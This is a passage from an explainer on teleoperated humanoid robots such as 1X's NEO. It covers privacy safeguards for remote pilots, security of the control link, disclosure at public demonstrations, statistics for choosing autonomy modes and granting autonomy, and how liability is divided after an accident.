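The company's product page uses both "guide" and "remotely supervise" to describe what the Expert will do with NEO, which could mean direct piloting or supervised autonomy. Fortune describes direct piloting. The difference matters little for privacy, because the Expert needs the camera feed either way.

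Owners can pilot NEO too, so the person looking through its cameras may be a family member, and not everyone in the house will want this.

### What 1X has shipped

1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a company post from April, reports that customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days, a full year's production. Under 1X's *PRE-ORDER TERMS* (2025), a reservation only buys a place on a waiting list, and the deposit is refundable until 14 days after 1X invites the customer to buy. In the April post, 1X promised the first deliveries in 2026 but warned that some customers would wait longer. At that point, most new robots were going to 1X staff for testing at home.

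*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, but *1X*, Contrary Research's company profile for investors, states that consumer deployments have started. Both could be right if the profile counts robots in employees' homes. As of early December, 1X does not appear to have announced a delivery to a paying customer.

The company also does not appear to have published how much of NEO's work is piloted, and its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has given different impressions. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich said remote operators would do most of the work at first. According to Token Runner, Børnich wrote on X in October 2025 of hoping to ship "a mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* ("Major upgrade for the 1X NEO's hands"), cites a WIRED report that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely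 controlled some of the movements in a July video of NEO's new hands. Early owners will probably need Experts often.

### The promised safeguards

1X's product page documents the scheduled sessions and describes lights around NEO's ears that show the robot's "state and status". The information about the owner's approval, the blurring of people and the no-go zones comes from press reports that cite the company or Børnich. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the ears turn blue when a remote operator takes over and that owners can end a task in the app at any time. Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* also attributes the ear signal to 1X. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes a 1X FAQ stating that owners can opt out of having their data used to improve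 NEO.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sessions | 1X | The owner books days ahead, without knowing who will be at home |
| Owner's approval | Reported by The Jerusalem Post | Someone else has the owner's phone or password |
| Blurred people | Reported by The Robot Report; only a possibility according to Road to VR | The software misses a face, and voices and documents stay clear |
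| No-go zones | Reported by The Robot Report | The cameras see through an open door, or the robot misjudges where it is |
| Ear lights during remote control | Reported by BGR and Gadget Review | A guest can't see the light or doesn't know what it means |
| Ending a task in the app | Reported by BGR | Only people with the app can do it, and it may need a working network |
| Opting out of data use | 1X's FAQ, quoted by TechRadar | A trained model can't easily forget what it has learned |

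A promise in an interview is weaker than one in a contract. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (27 October 2025) covers names, payment details and use of the website, but doesn't list video or sound from the robot, or Expert sessions. Customers have to consent to it when they pre-order, but that can hardly count as agreeing to be filmed at home. Boston Dynamics, by contrast, explains in a separate *Spot Privacy Notice* that it may receive performance data from its four-legged robot. 1X may publish something similar before it delivers NEO. Until then, buyers should look for each safeguard in the terms of sale, which the company shows only at the time of purchase.

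### Permitting a session

A household or workplace could treat each session like a visit from a repair firm:

1. Agree on the job, the rooms, the start and end times, and whether anyone will keep a recording.
2. Tell everyone who will be within range of the cameras and microphones, and get their agreement.
3. Put away letters, medicines and open laptops, and lock any room that is off limits.
4. Have someone on site approve the start and test the stop command. The robot should announce aloud that a person is now in control.
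5. Afterwards, confirm that the pilot has disconnected and check the record of the session.

The owner's approval doesn't cover anyone else. If a guest objects, the owner should cancel the session or send the robot to another room and shut the door. Parents can decide for their own children, but not for a friend's child who has come to play. A cleaner or carer may feel unable to refuse, so the owner should book sessions for when that person is out.

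Privacy law varies between American states. TechRadar counted only 20 states with data privacy laws in April 2025. Sony couldn't sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois, which has strict rules on biometric data such as face scans. California and several other states generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it.

People also stop noticing the robot. Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product and design, lives with a NEO and told Koetsier in *Neo humanoid robot* that it feels normal within a few minutes, although some visitors take longer. Someone who has stopped noticing the robot may also forget that a stranger can look through its cameras, so the household needs to be told about every remote session.

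Employees are in a harder position than guests because they can rarely say no to an employer without risk. For that reason, European data protection authorities generally don't accept their consent as valid. An employer there usually needs another legal basis, and has to explain what the robot records and why. Employers elsewhere would be wise to do the same, and to promise in writing not to use the footage to rate staff. Otherwise a robot brought in to move crates can also be used to monitor the people working near it. The pilot may well work for the manufacturer, so the contract should also specify who may watch and from which country. NEO can't be used in workplaces yet because its pre-order terms allow only domestic use.

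### What the pilot sees and what the company keeps

NEO has two fisheye cameras, which capture a very wide view, and four microphones that can focus on sound from one direction. Turning the robot to face the wall would therefore not guarantee privacy. A recording can also contain things the pilot never saw, because the pilot's headset may show only part of the cameras' view.

Blurring has to happen on the robot, before the video leaves the house. If it happens in the pilot's headset, the company still receives clear pictures. It will also miss some faces. At 30 frames a second, software that misses a face in 1% of frames would let through this many clear pictures in an hour:

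30 × 3,600 × 0.01 = 1,080

Blurring must also leave a visible outline, because a pilot who can't see a toddler could walk the robot into one.

The news site Ynet reports that 1X will let owners keep a remotely controlled NEO out of rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Owners should check whether the same zones apply when the robot works on its own. A locked door is more reliable because it also blocks the cameras and doesn't depend on the robot's map.

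Expert Mode is partly meant to collect recordings that NEO can learn from. According to TechRadar, 1X states in the FAQ that it doesn't sell this data or use it to build a profile of the owner. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, told TechRadar that it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data. Opting out is therefore most effective before the first session. McGee also warned that police or a court could demand recordings that the owner thought were private.

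Many people can also see the recordings. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers who labelled pictures for AI training had posted some from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The people in the test homes had agreed to data collection, but probably not to having the pictures shared online.

### Showing that a person is in control, and ending the session

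In the Wall Street Journal's test of NEO, a voice from the robot said, "I am a remote operator in a different room in the building." Guests can understand an announcement like this immediately, without the explanation a blue light needs. The robot should also show the light, because it stays on after the announcement and alerts people who arrive later. If ordinary software controls the light, an intruder who takes over the robot may be able to turn it off. A light wired into the camera circuit, as on some laptops, would be harder to disable.

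Everyone in the room needs a way to end the remote session, including a guest without the app and a frightened child. A spoken "stop" and a clearly marked button would work for most people. Either one should cut the pilot's video and audio immediately, even if the robot still has to put down a plate it is holding.

### Securing the control link

Even if everyone agrees to remote access, an unauthorized person could still gain access. Børnich acknowledged that some risk of a breach always remains despite several layers of protection, according to The Jerusalem Post.

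Authentication verifies the identity of a person or machine. Pilots should need more than a password, and the robot and the company's server should verify each other. Each permission should be narrow, so that a stolen login is useless most of the time. For example, a permission might let one named pilot control one robot from 2 pm to 2.30 pm on Tuesday, after which the robot rejects that pilot's commands.

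Authentication can't stop employees from misusing access they are allowed to have. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had watched thousands of videos from women's bedrooms and bathrooms. A robot company should therefore log every connection, show the log to the owner and give pilots no access outside their sessions.

Encryption scrambles the video, sound and commands so that an eavesdropper can't read them, and it can also reveal whether anyone has altered them. Each robot should have its own keys, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others. Commands also need a time stamp so that the robot can reject old ones, whether an attacker has resent them or the network has delayed them. Encryption doesn't protect the robot if an intruder already controls the pilot's computer.

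The robot itself should enforce limits on speed, force, session length and which rooms it can enter, because a limit in the pilot's software no longer applies if someone connects with different software. According to Road to VR, Børnich said that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. If that is a software rule, it should apply to pilots too, including 1X's own.

Finally, the emergency stop beside the robot should overrule any remote command and, once the robot is standing still, disconnect it from the network.

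Researchers have found serious security weaknesses in humanoids already on sale. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. It could give someone within wireless range full control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. Unitree said within days that it had fixed most of the problems. That same month, the security firm Alias Robotics reported in a study that a G1 was sending sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its owner. Neither finding concerns NEO, but site operators should keep any humanoid on a separate network, install updates promptly and ask how long the maker will supply them.

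### Surveillance and the value of remote work

A pilot did every chore in the Wall Street Journal's test of NEO, but 1X maintains that the robot opened a door and put away dishes by itself in the launch video, and the company labelled those scenes. InsideEVs gathered some of the harshest criticism of NEO, including a blog post that called it "100% teleoperation" and went too far in accusing 1X of deception.

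The company's need for data is a more serious objection. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," Børnich has said. Road to VR describes his view of privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more its owner shares. A household that wants more privacy may therefore get a worse robot for the same $20,000, and the company has a reason to make sharing the default.

TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, about 39% called it awful and a breach of privacy, and only 6% were happy with it. The largest group, 47%, were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. The respondents were volunteers from a technology site's audience, so the general public may feel differently.

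Supporters reply that people already let cleaners, plumbers and electricians into their homes. According to The Robot Report, Kyle Vogt, who is building a home robot at The Bot Company, pointed to Airbnb and Uber, which also raised privacy worries and are now ordinary. The comparison is fair when it comes to trusting a stranger. A remote pilot can't pocket valuables, and a good log would show everything the robot did. But a plumber doesn't usually film the visit, and the owner can see when the plumber has left.

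Remote work through robots can also be valuable in itself. At the DAWN café in Tokyo, people with severe disabilities serve customers through robots they control from home or hospital. The robots are much simpler than humanoids, and customers know they are talking to a person, which is much of the appeal. The Robot Report also describes remote work through robots as a business opportunity, since one research firm valued home cleaning and maid services at about $386 billion in 2024. According to Token Runner, the head of Zeroth, another robot company, says homes will need remote piloting for safety.

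These benefits come from the pilot's work and don't require the company to keep the video. A company could sell the session as a service and ask separately for permission to train on the recording. Owners should ask whether they can refuse that permission and still book an Expert at the same price.

### Disclosure at public demonstrations

People who watch a robot in public also need to know who is controlling it. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus humanoid folding a shirt, and later added that it couldn't yet do this autonomously. Viewers had already noticed a pilot's hand at the edge of the frame.

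That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Musk told the crowd the robots would walk among them but didn't mention pilots. Bloomberg later reported that Tesla staff had controlled many of the interactions remotely, and in one guest's video a robot said a human was assisting it. Guests who didn't ask could easily have thought they were talking to software. That affects their opinion of the robot and also their privacy, because people may tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a stranger.

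Later evidence is less clear. BGR writes only that an Optimus was "seemingly busted for teleoperation" at a tech expo in 2025. In a clip from a Tesla event in Miami that December, an Optimus knocks over some water bottles, lifts its hands to its head as if removing a headset, and falls backwards. The gesture suggests a pilot but doesn't prove it. Customers can't yet check for themselves because Tesla has put off deliveries until late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

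Makers label their videos inconsistently. Token Runner found that Unitree marked one post in September 2026 "Fully Autonomous" but put no label on the launch of its newest robot a month later. In NEO's launch video, on-screen text marked the autonomous scenes, and Børnich confirmed that everything presented that way was "100% autonomous". Viewers had to infer that a person might be steering the robot in the other scenes. The company's post of the video on X, which has more than 69 million impressions, had no label in its text.

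The NESS (2025), a sceptics' blog, recommends asking of every demonstration whether the robot is autonomous, pre-programmed or teleoperated. The pre-programmed option is easy to forget. A robot replaying a recorded dance has no pilot, but it would not adjust if someone moved the furniture. A useful video label would give the control mode for each scene, the playback speed and the number of failed attempts. At a live event, the robot can tell each guest that a person is listening.

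## Choosing the mode for a task and deciding when to change it

A site operator should choose a mode for each combination of robot, task and site. A robot's success at moving totes in a fenced aisle is no evidence of how it will handle knives in a kitchen. The software version also matters. According to *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), autonomy is a property of the control system, not the body, so an update can change how independently the same robot works.

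### Six questions about the task

1. How bad would the worst likely error be? A dropped tote costs a few minutes, but a humanoid that falls on someone can injure them badly.
2. How soon would harm follow the first sign of trouble?
3. Could a person react in that time?
4. How familiar is the task? A learned policy copes best with objects and rooms like those in its training data, so an unfamiliar job needs more human control.
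5. How good is the link at its worst? A fast average is little help if the delay jumps whenever the robot walks behind a metal shelf.
6. What would human access cost in privacy and labour?

If no mode gives acceptable answers, the robot should not do the task.

The second and third questions need some arithmetic. In the wine-glass example, the equipment added 0.2 seconds of delay and the pilot took 0.25 seconds to react. The robot also needs time to stop, up to 1 second for the G1 in the Siemens test cell:

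0.2 s + 0.25 s + 1.0 s = 1.45 s

A supervisor needs longer than a pilot because their hands are not on the controls. If they react about as quickly as drivers taking over an automated car, who averaged 2.7 seconds, the total is 3.9 seconds. A pilot can prevent harm only with at least about a second and a half of warning, and a supervisor only with about four seconds. Preventing harm that gives less warning requires onboard software, a lower speed or a fence.

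Labour costs differ just as much. A warehouse robot that works 20 hours a day would need 140 hours of piloting a week, or three and a half full-time pilots, without allowing for breaks. If one supervisor looks after five such robots at once, each robot needs 28 hours of labour a week. Supervised autonomy can also be better for privacy, if people see the camera feed only when the robot sends a request for help.

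### When piloting is the more dangerous choice

A teleoperated humanoid can cause harm even when its pilot is careful. It can hit a child because the video reached the pilot late, and its balance software can fail in any mode. Eide and Holt's claim that a teleoperated system "can cause harm only when its human operator does" is therefore wrong for humanoids.

On a slow link with 0.8 seconds of delay, the pilot in the example needs 2.05 seconds to stop the robot, which could walk almost 2.9 metres in that time at 1.4 metres a second. The automatic stop in the Siemens cell needed at most 1.1 seconds, or about 1.5 metres at the same speed, so it is safer as long as the sensors detect the person. Sensors are good at measuring distance, but a human is much better at noticing that someone looks unsteady. Piloting therefore suits slow hazards that need judgement, and onboard control suits fast ones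 that are easy to measure. A piloted robot can meet both kinds of hazard, so it should keep its onboard limits.

Electrek (2026) describes three crashes in which a Tesla robotaxi got stuck, and a remote operator took over and crashed it. In July 2025 an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In the second crash, in January 2026, a car hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. A third crash followed in Houston. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two, so someone with a direct view was already in the car.

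Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. The operators also got the hard cases, which the software could not handle. The crashes do show that a remote person can turn a stationary machine into a moving hazard, though they don't prove that the software would have done better. If a stuck humanoid is standing safely out of the way, it may be better to leave it there until someone on site can look at it.

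Waymo gives its remote staff a smaller role. They advise the car but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a team in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. On a slow link, a humanoid's supervisor could likewise choose an object or mark a place to stand and leave the movement to the robot. Advice can still be wrong, as it was when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus.

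Robot sites have no agreed limit for delay that they could adopt. Senator Markey's office found that delays varied across the seven car companies it questioned, and concluded that each company was deciding for itself how much delay was dangerous. A site can set its own limit based on the time left before harm would occur. The limit should also be stricter when no trained person is near the robot, much as the office wants tougher safeguards for cars without a backup driver.

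### Dividing the work by stage

Different parts of a task can use different modes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper recommends first considering the effects on the people involved, including their workload, their awareness of the situation and the skills they may lose, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

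For a robot unloading a dishwasher, the result might look like this:

| Stage | What it involves | Sensible division |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding the items in the rack | Software |
| Analysing it | Telling a plate from a knife or a cracked glass | Software, which marks items it is unsure about |
| Deciding | Choosing what to lift, and whether to lift it | Software for plates and cups, a person for knives and marked items |
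| Acting | Grasping and carrying | Software, within fixed limits on speed and force |

Parasuraman and colleagues were wary of automating risky decisions but made an exception for emergencies that leave no time for a person to respond. Their example was a nuclear reactor that automatically lowers its control rods when it detects a serious fault. The same reasoning supports letting a humanoid stop its own hand before it hits someone.

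An experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports treating the stages separately. Automating the action helped people most during normal operation but, as in the studies of supervisors, made it harder to recover from a failure. Performance was worse when the person and the machine generated options together than when either did so alone. A robot that needs a decision should therefore offer the supervisor a short list of options instead of planning jointly with them.

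Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted this kind of thinking to robots. The important question is not what a robot can do but what it should do, argue Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a technical report from 2012. Their shorter 2014 paper sets out ten levels, according to who senses, plans and acts:

| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting |
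|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Person | Person | Person |
| Teleoperation; assisted teleoperation | Both | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Both | Person | Robot |
| Decision support; shared control led by the person; shared control led by the robot | Both | Both | Robot |
| Executive control | Robot | Both | Robot |
| Supervisory control | Both | Robot | Robot |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |

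The method in the 2014 paper starts with the task, then moves to which parts the robot should do and how well it can do them. The next step is to assign a level of autonomy, and the last is to check how that level affects the people involved. This order stops a buyer from starting with the highest level the manufacturer offers.

### What a single scale leaves out

Any numbered scale groups different arrangements at the same level. In the table above, three of Beer and colleagues' levels divide the work identically and differ only in who takes the lead. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote a scale for lawmakers with three levels, the lowest of which covers scripted robots, piloted robots and robots under shared control. That level includes both a piloted robot, which has a person making decisions the whole time, and a scripted robot that may have nobody watching when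 a toddler walks up.

An autonomy scale also doesn't show whether a robot can refuse a command. A piloted robot ranks near the bottom, yet its software may be able to block a dangerous one. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants machines to have this ability and compares it to a guide dog that won't lead its owner into traffic. Mirsky also gives a much more extreme example, a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. A site should let a robot refuse to move, which is predictable and usually safe, but should not let it break out, because the fence justified leaving it unsupervised.

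Several researchers use more than one scale. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) separates human involvement while the robot runs from involvement beforehand, which distinguishes a scripted robot from one with a learned policy even if neither has a pilot. A Chinese framework grades humanoids from L1 to L5 on perception, decision-making, execution and interaction, according to China Daily (2025). This gives a buyer more detail than one number, but it measures ability and doesn't settle what the robot should be allowed to do in a particular building.

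*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, comes closest to what a site needs. It recommends reporting what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. A site operator could record these for each task, along with how quickly the responsible person can stop the robot and how many other robots that person is watching.

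### The levels and limits in the LEA proposal

*Levels of Earned Autonomy* (LEA), the Wybe Labs draft that also contains the fallback steps, makes the combination of robot, task and site its formal unit. It calls the permission for each combination a "grant", so one robot can hold several grants at different levels. Eide and Holt list six levels, which roughly match the three modes:

| Level | LEA's name | Nearest mode |
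|---|---|---|
| A0 | Teleoperated | Direct piloting |
| A1 | Assisted execution | Pilot-assist |
| A2 | Supervised task autonomy | Supervised autonomy, with someone watching |
| A3 | Conditional autonomy | Supervised autonomy, with long periods unwatched |
| A4 | Limited high autonomy | Supervised autonomy within strict limits, with little human involvement |
| A5 | Open autonomy | None, and LEA offers no way to qualify for it |

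Human contact and the way the robot learns both limit the level it can reach:

| Condition | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Physically helping a person | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions on a person's body | A1 |
| Software that stays fixed, or changes only through tested releases | A4 |
| Learning on site | A3 |
| Learning from a whole fleet | A2, unless each site controls its own updates |

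Training a home robot on recordings made in many households would probably count as fleet learning. If so, someone would have to watch the robot work unless each home's updates went through a separate check.

LEA states no cap based on place, but place restricts which evidence counts. LEA has three classes of place: controlled industrial sites, certified institutions such as care homes, and private households. Evidence from one class can't support permission in a higher one, so a perfect factory record would not help a robot qualify for a private household. This is strict but reasonable, because factory work doesn't test how a robot behaves around toddlers, pets or fragile household items.

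Each grant starts as provisional. Eide and Holt give an example of the requirements for A3, for a robot that works near people in an institution without physically helping them:

- At least 400 supervised hours on that kind of task at that site.
- At most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those that the robot's behaviour caused.
- Correct use of the fallback steps at least 98% of the time.
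- No unresolved minor injury, near miss or anything worse.

They call these numbers proposals and state that nobody has validated them in practice.

A grant that stops meeting its conditions drops one level automatically. A minor injury or near miss suspends it, and an injury that needs treatment ends it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for software agents, similarly requires evidence and a person's recorded approval for promotion but no approval for demotion. That makes sense for robots too, since an unnecessary demotion wastes some staff time and a late one could let the robot injure somebody.

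The automatic drop is flawed because a lower level is not always safer. Going from A2 to A1 hands the work to a pilot, who may have a slow link and not know what just happened. The robot should first reach a safe state, then continue at the lower level only when the right person is ready.

### Testing the 400-hour threshold

One intervention in 400 hours is exactly 0.25 per 100 hours, so it meets LEA's limit. But a worse robot could get the same result by luck. If interventions happen independently and at a steady rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count. To find the highest plausible rate, let m be the expected number of interventions in 400 hours, and find the value at which a robot would have one or none only 5% of the time:

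e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.74

4.74 ÷ 400 hours ≈ 1.2 per 100 hours

At the one-sided 95% upper bound, the record is compatible with a robot that needs help almost five times as often as the limit allows.

With no interventions at all, the equation becomes e^(−m) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 3. The time needed to demonstrate the limit is then:

3 ÷ 0.0025 per hour = 1,200 hours

If there is one intervention along the way, it takes about 1,900 hours.

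A longer test has its own drawback, because good robots fail it too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents, requires a power analysis before any promotion, meaning a calculation of how likely the test is to recognise a system that is good enough. For the two robot tests, the chances of passing are:

| True interventions per 100 hours | At most one in 400 hours | None in 1,200 hours |
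|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.10 | 94% | 30% |
| 0.25 (the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 1.00 | 9% | Under 0.01% |

LEA's test passes two in five robots that are twice as bad as the limit. The stricter test rejects nearly all of these robots, but also 70% of those well within the limit. A site could decide after 400 hours whether to watch the robot less closely, then keep counting before giving it more freedom.

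The hours also accumulate much faster in a warehouse. A robot working 20 hours a day reaches 400 hours in 20 days and 1,200 in 60. A home robot that unloads the dishwasher for 20 minutes a day would take more than three years to reach 400 hours and almost ten to reach 1,200. For short household jobs, counting attempts makes more sense.

Updates make this harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a track record describes only the version that produced it. If the manufacturer changes the learned policy every month, even the warehouse robot never completes 1,200 hours on one version. Pooling the hours of several identical robots at the same site would help, but LEA's rules are for one robot at a time.

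The 98% requirement for the fallback steps has the same problem. The robot would have to perform them correctly in 149 out of 149 trials to show 98% reliability with 95% confidence. A reliable robot may take years to need the fallback steps that many times, so the site would have to stage most of the tests.

A low count can also mean that the supervisor wasn't paying attention. Suppose a robot needs help three times in 400 hours, which is three times the limit. If the supervisor notices only a third of the problems, as people did with steadily reliable automation in the flight-simulator experiment, the supervisor intervenes once and the robot passes.

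The site should therefore have someone else check a sample of recordings and finished work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against promotion when people approve more of a system's work unchanged but also have to undo more of it afterwards. At a robot site, this would mean fewer interventions but more damaged totes. The site should also log every intervention and have a second person decide which ones the robot caused. Otherwise a manager who wants the robot promoted can attribute its failures to something else, such as the floor.

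### Three tasks for the same robot

Suppose a company owns a two-legged humanoid with a good learned policy and wants to use it for three jobs.

| Question | Moving totes in a fenced area | Unloading a dishwasher at home | Helping a person stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely error | Damaged goods | A dropped knife, or a fall onto a child | The person falls, or the robot falls on them |
| Time before harm | Usually minutes | 0.4 seconds for a dropped glass | Less than a second |
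| Can a person react? | Yes | To a bad plan, but not to a slip | Only someone within arm's reach |
| Familiarity | High | Mixed | Low, because every person moves differently |
| Link | Site network, which can be tested | Home Wi-Fi, which varies | Too slow for the lift, however good |
| Privacy and labour | Little privacy cost, but piloting is expensive | High privacy cost | Very high privacy cost, and a carer is needed anyway |
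| Choice | Supervised autonomy | Supervised autonomy for easy items, and a person for the rest | None of the three modes yet |

The tote task is the easiest case. The fence keeps people out of reach, so most errors only cause delays, and one supervisor can look after several robots. If anyone opens the gate, the robot should stop, because no supervisor could react fast enough to a person walking in. After a new type of tote, a changed layout or a software update, a supervisor should watch the robot continuously again until it has a new track record.

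The intervention count can also trigger closer control. A robot that needs help an average of 0.25 times per 100 hours has only a 2.6% chance of needing it twice or more in any 100-hour block. If two interventions in a block put a robot back under continuous watching, that robot, working 20 hours a day, would be put back unnecessarily about twice a year. A robot that needed help four times as often would usually be put back within a few weeks.

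In the kitchen, the robot can unload plates and cups while an adult is home to watch and stop it. It should leave knives and anything it can't identify in the rack. The owner can put a knife away in a few seconds, without a stranger looking through the cameras. If the owner can't do this, pilot-assist is the next choice, provided everyone at home agrees and the link is fast enough that day. The robot should pause when a child or pet comes near. After a breakage, an update or a move to another kitchen, someone should again watch every item until the robot has unloaded several full loads without help.

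Helping a person stand is different because the robot has no safe state halfway through. If it freezes, it leaves the person half out of their chair, and if it loses power, it may fall on them. LEA would allow up to A2 with live supervision, but a supervisor in another building can't catch the person if they fall. Direct piloting is no better, since the pilot faces even more delay and usually can't feel the person's weight. For now, a carer or an ordinary standing aid is the right choice.

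A robot with a stable base might one day help a person stand up from a chair. The carer and the person would decide when to start, and onboard software would control the force, because only it could respond quickly enough. If the person felt pain, asked to stop or began to lose their balance, the robot would have to lower them gently back into the chair, with the carer close enough to take over by hand.

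## Working out who is answerable for harm

Choosing a suitable mode makes an accident less likely but can't rule one out. After an injury, someone has to explain what happened, but a different person may owe compensation and a third may deserve blame.

Suppose a hotel rents a humanoid robot to carry food in its dining room. A leasing company owns the robot, and a service company in another city employs the people who pilot and supervise the robot. The manufacturer writes and updates the software. The robot is carrying a 3-kilogram casserole dish between its palms, a metre above the floor, past a seated visitor when the dish slips and breaks the visitor's foot.

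It slipped because the palms pressed too lightly. Friction on both sides has to hold up the dish, so each palm needs at least this much force:

force = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

The dish weighs 29.4 newtons. When it is dry, the friction coefficient is 0.5 and each palm has to press with 29.4 newtons to hold it. When it is wet, the coefficient drops to 0.3 and each palm has to press with 49 newtons. The robot pressed with 40 newtons, which was enough for a dry dish but not a wet one. Steam had made the dish wet, and the cook who handed it over knew it was wet.

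A dish falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, about as long as a remote pilot's correction takes to have any effect, so no remote person could have saved it once it fell. Responsibility depends on who set the grip force, who chose a route past the visitor, and who knew the dish was wet.

### The same accident in each mode

| Party | Direct piloting | Pilot-assist | Supervised autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
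| Pilot | Chose the route and the squeeze, but couldn't feel the dish | Chose the route; software set the squeeze | Absent unless there was a takeover |
| Supervisor | Usually absent | Usually absent | Could stop the robot, but was busy with another |
| Service company | Trained the pilot and set the pace of work | Also decided how much pilots learned about the software | Gave one person ten robots |
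| Hotel | Handed over a wet dish and seated a guest beside the route | The same | Also approved the job for work without a pilot |
| Leasing company | Controlled maintenance, such as replacing worn palm pads | The same | The same |
| Manufacturer | Decided what the pilot could see and feel | Wrote the grip software | Trained and tested the learned policy |

Under direct piloting, the pilot is the most obvious person to blame, though more fairly for the route than for the grip. A pilot who sees a guest in the way can usually go around. But the pilot set the grip force without feeling the dish, and the camera picture may not have shown that it was wet. The service company could have banned carrying heavy things past seated guests, and if it paid pilots per delivery, it gave them a reason to take the shortest path. If most trained pilots would have made the same mistake with the same equipment,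 part of the fault lies with the manufacturer.

Pilot-assist splits control authority by function. In this version of the accident, the pilot has full authority over the route and the software has full authority over the grip, so a single figure such as "software 50%" would describe neither. The pilot is still answerable for passing so close to the visitor, but not for the 40 newtons, unless the screen showed the dish slipping and the pilot carried on.

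Under supervised autonomy, the software chose both the route and the grip. Suppose its monitor raised an alarm two seconds before the dish fell, while the supervisor was helping another robot. Someone supervising ten robots can seldom respond that quickly, so the warning was no use. The service company decided how many robots to assign to each supervisor. The manufacturer could have programmed the robot to grip harder or lower the dish as soon as the alarm went off. The supervisor had very little control over any of this, yet may be the only person named in the record of the unanswered alarm.

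Fewer parties are involved when the robot works in a home. During an Expert Mode session with NEO, 1X would be both the manufacturer and the pilot's employer, and the householder would be both owner and site operator. If the householder pilots the robot, they are also answerable for their choices as pilot.

### What the log has to contain

An investigator can't answer these questions from a video of the accident alone. The robot and the control station need to record at least the following:

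| Log entry | What it settles about the dish |
|---|---|
| Mode, and the time of every change | Whether anyone was driving |
| Control authority over each function at each instant | Who set the grip and who set the route |
| The pilot's command, the software's command, the final command and the measured movement | Whether the software changed the pilot's command, and whether the robot carried out the result |
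| Delay of the video and of the commands | Whether the pilot could have seen the slip in time |
| Time of each alarm, its appearance on the screen and the response | Whether a person had any warning |
| The robot's own video, and the picture on the pilot's display | Whether the wet surface was visible to the pilot |
| Software version, settings and safety limits | Whether a recent update changed the grip |
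| Name of the person on duty, and the state of their other robots | Whether the supervisor was free to respond |

Most of this takes little storage. Suppose a robot has 75 joint movements, like NEO, and records four values for each one 100 times a second, using four bytes per value:

75 × 4 × 100 × 4 = 120,000 bytes a second

That is about 8.6 gigabytes in a 20-hour day. Video takes up more space and shows people who never agreed to appear in it. The robot can overwrite its video after about an hour, unless its sensors detect an impact or someone reports an accident. The other entries are worth keeping for years, because an injured person may not sue straight away.

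### How a missing entry changes the answer

Suppose pilot-assist blends the two grip commands equally, and the log contains only the final 40 newtons. Two opposite accidents would leave the same record:

| Pilot's command | Software's command | Final command | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 N | 20 N | 40 N | The software weakened a grip that would have held |
| 20 N | 60 N | 40 N | The pilot weakened a grip that would have held |

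The first points to the manufacturer and the second to the pilot. If the log also contains the pilot's command and the software's share, λ, an investigator can calculate the software's command. With a blended command of 40 newtons, a pilot's command of 60 newtons and a λ of 0.5, the software must have commanded (40 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 20 newtons. If the log records the software's command as well, the investigator can also check that the blend worked as designed.

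A handover is even more sensitive, because a few tenths of a second can move the blame from one party to another. Suppose the robot is working on its own when the slip alarm goes off, and a pilot is free to take over:

| Seconds after the alarm | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | The pilot presses the takeover button |
| 1.4 | The robot starts following the pilot's hands |
| 1.6 | The robot's palms move apart |
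| 1.9 | The dish falls |

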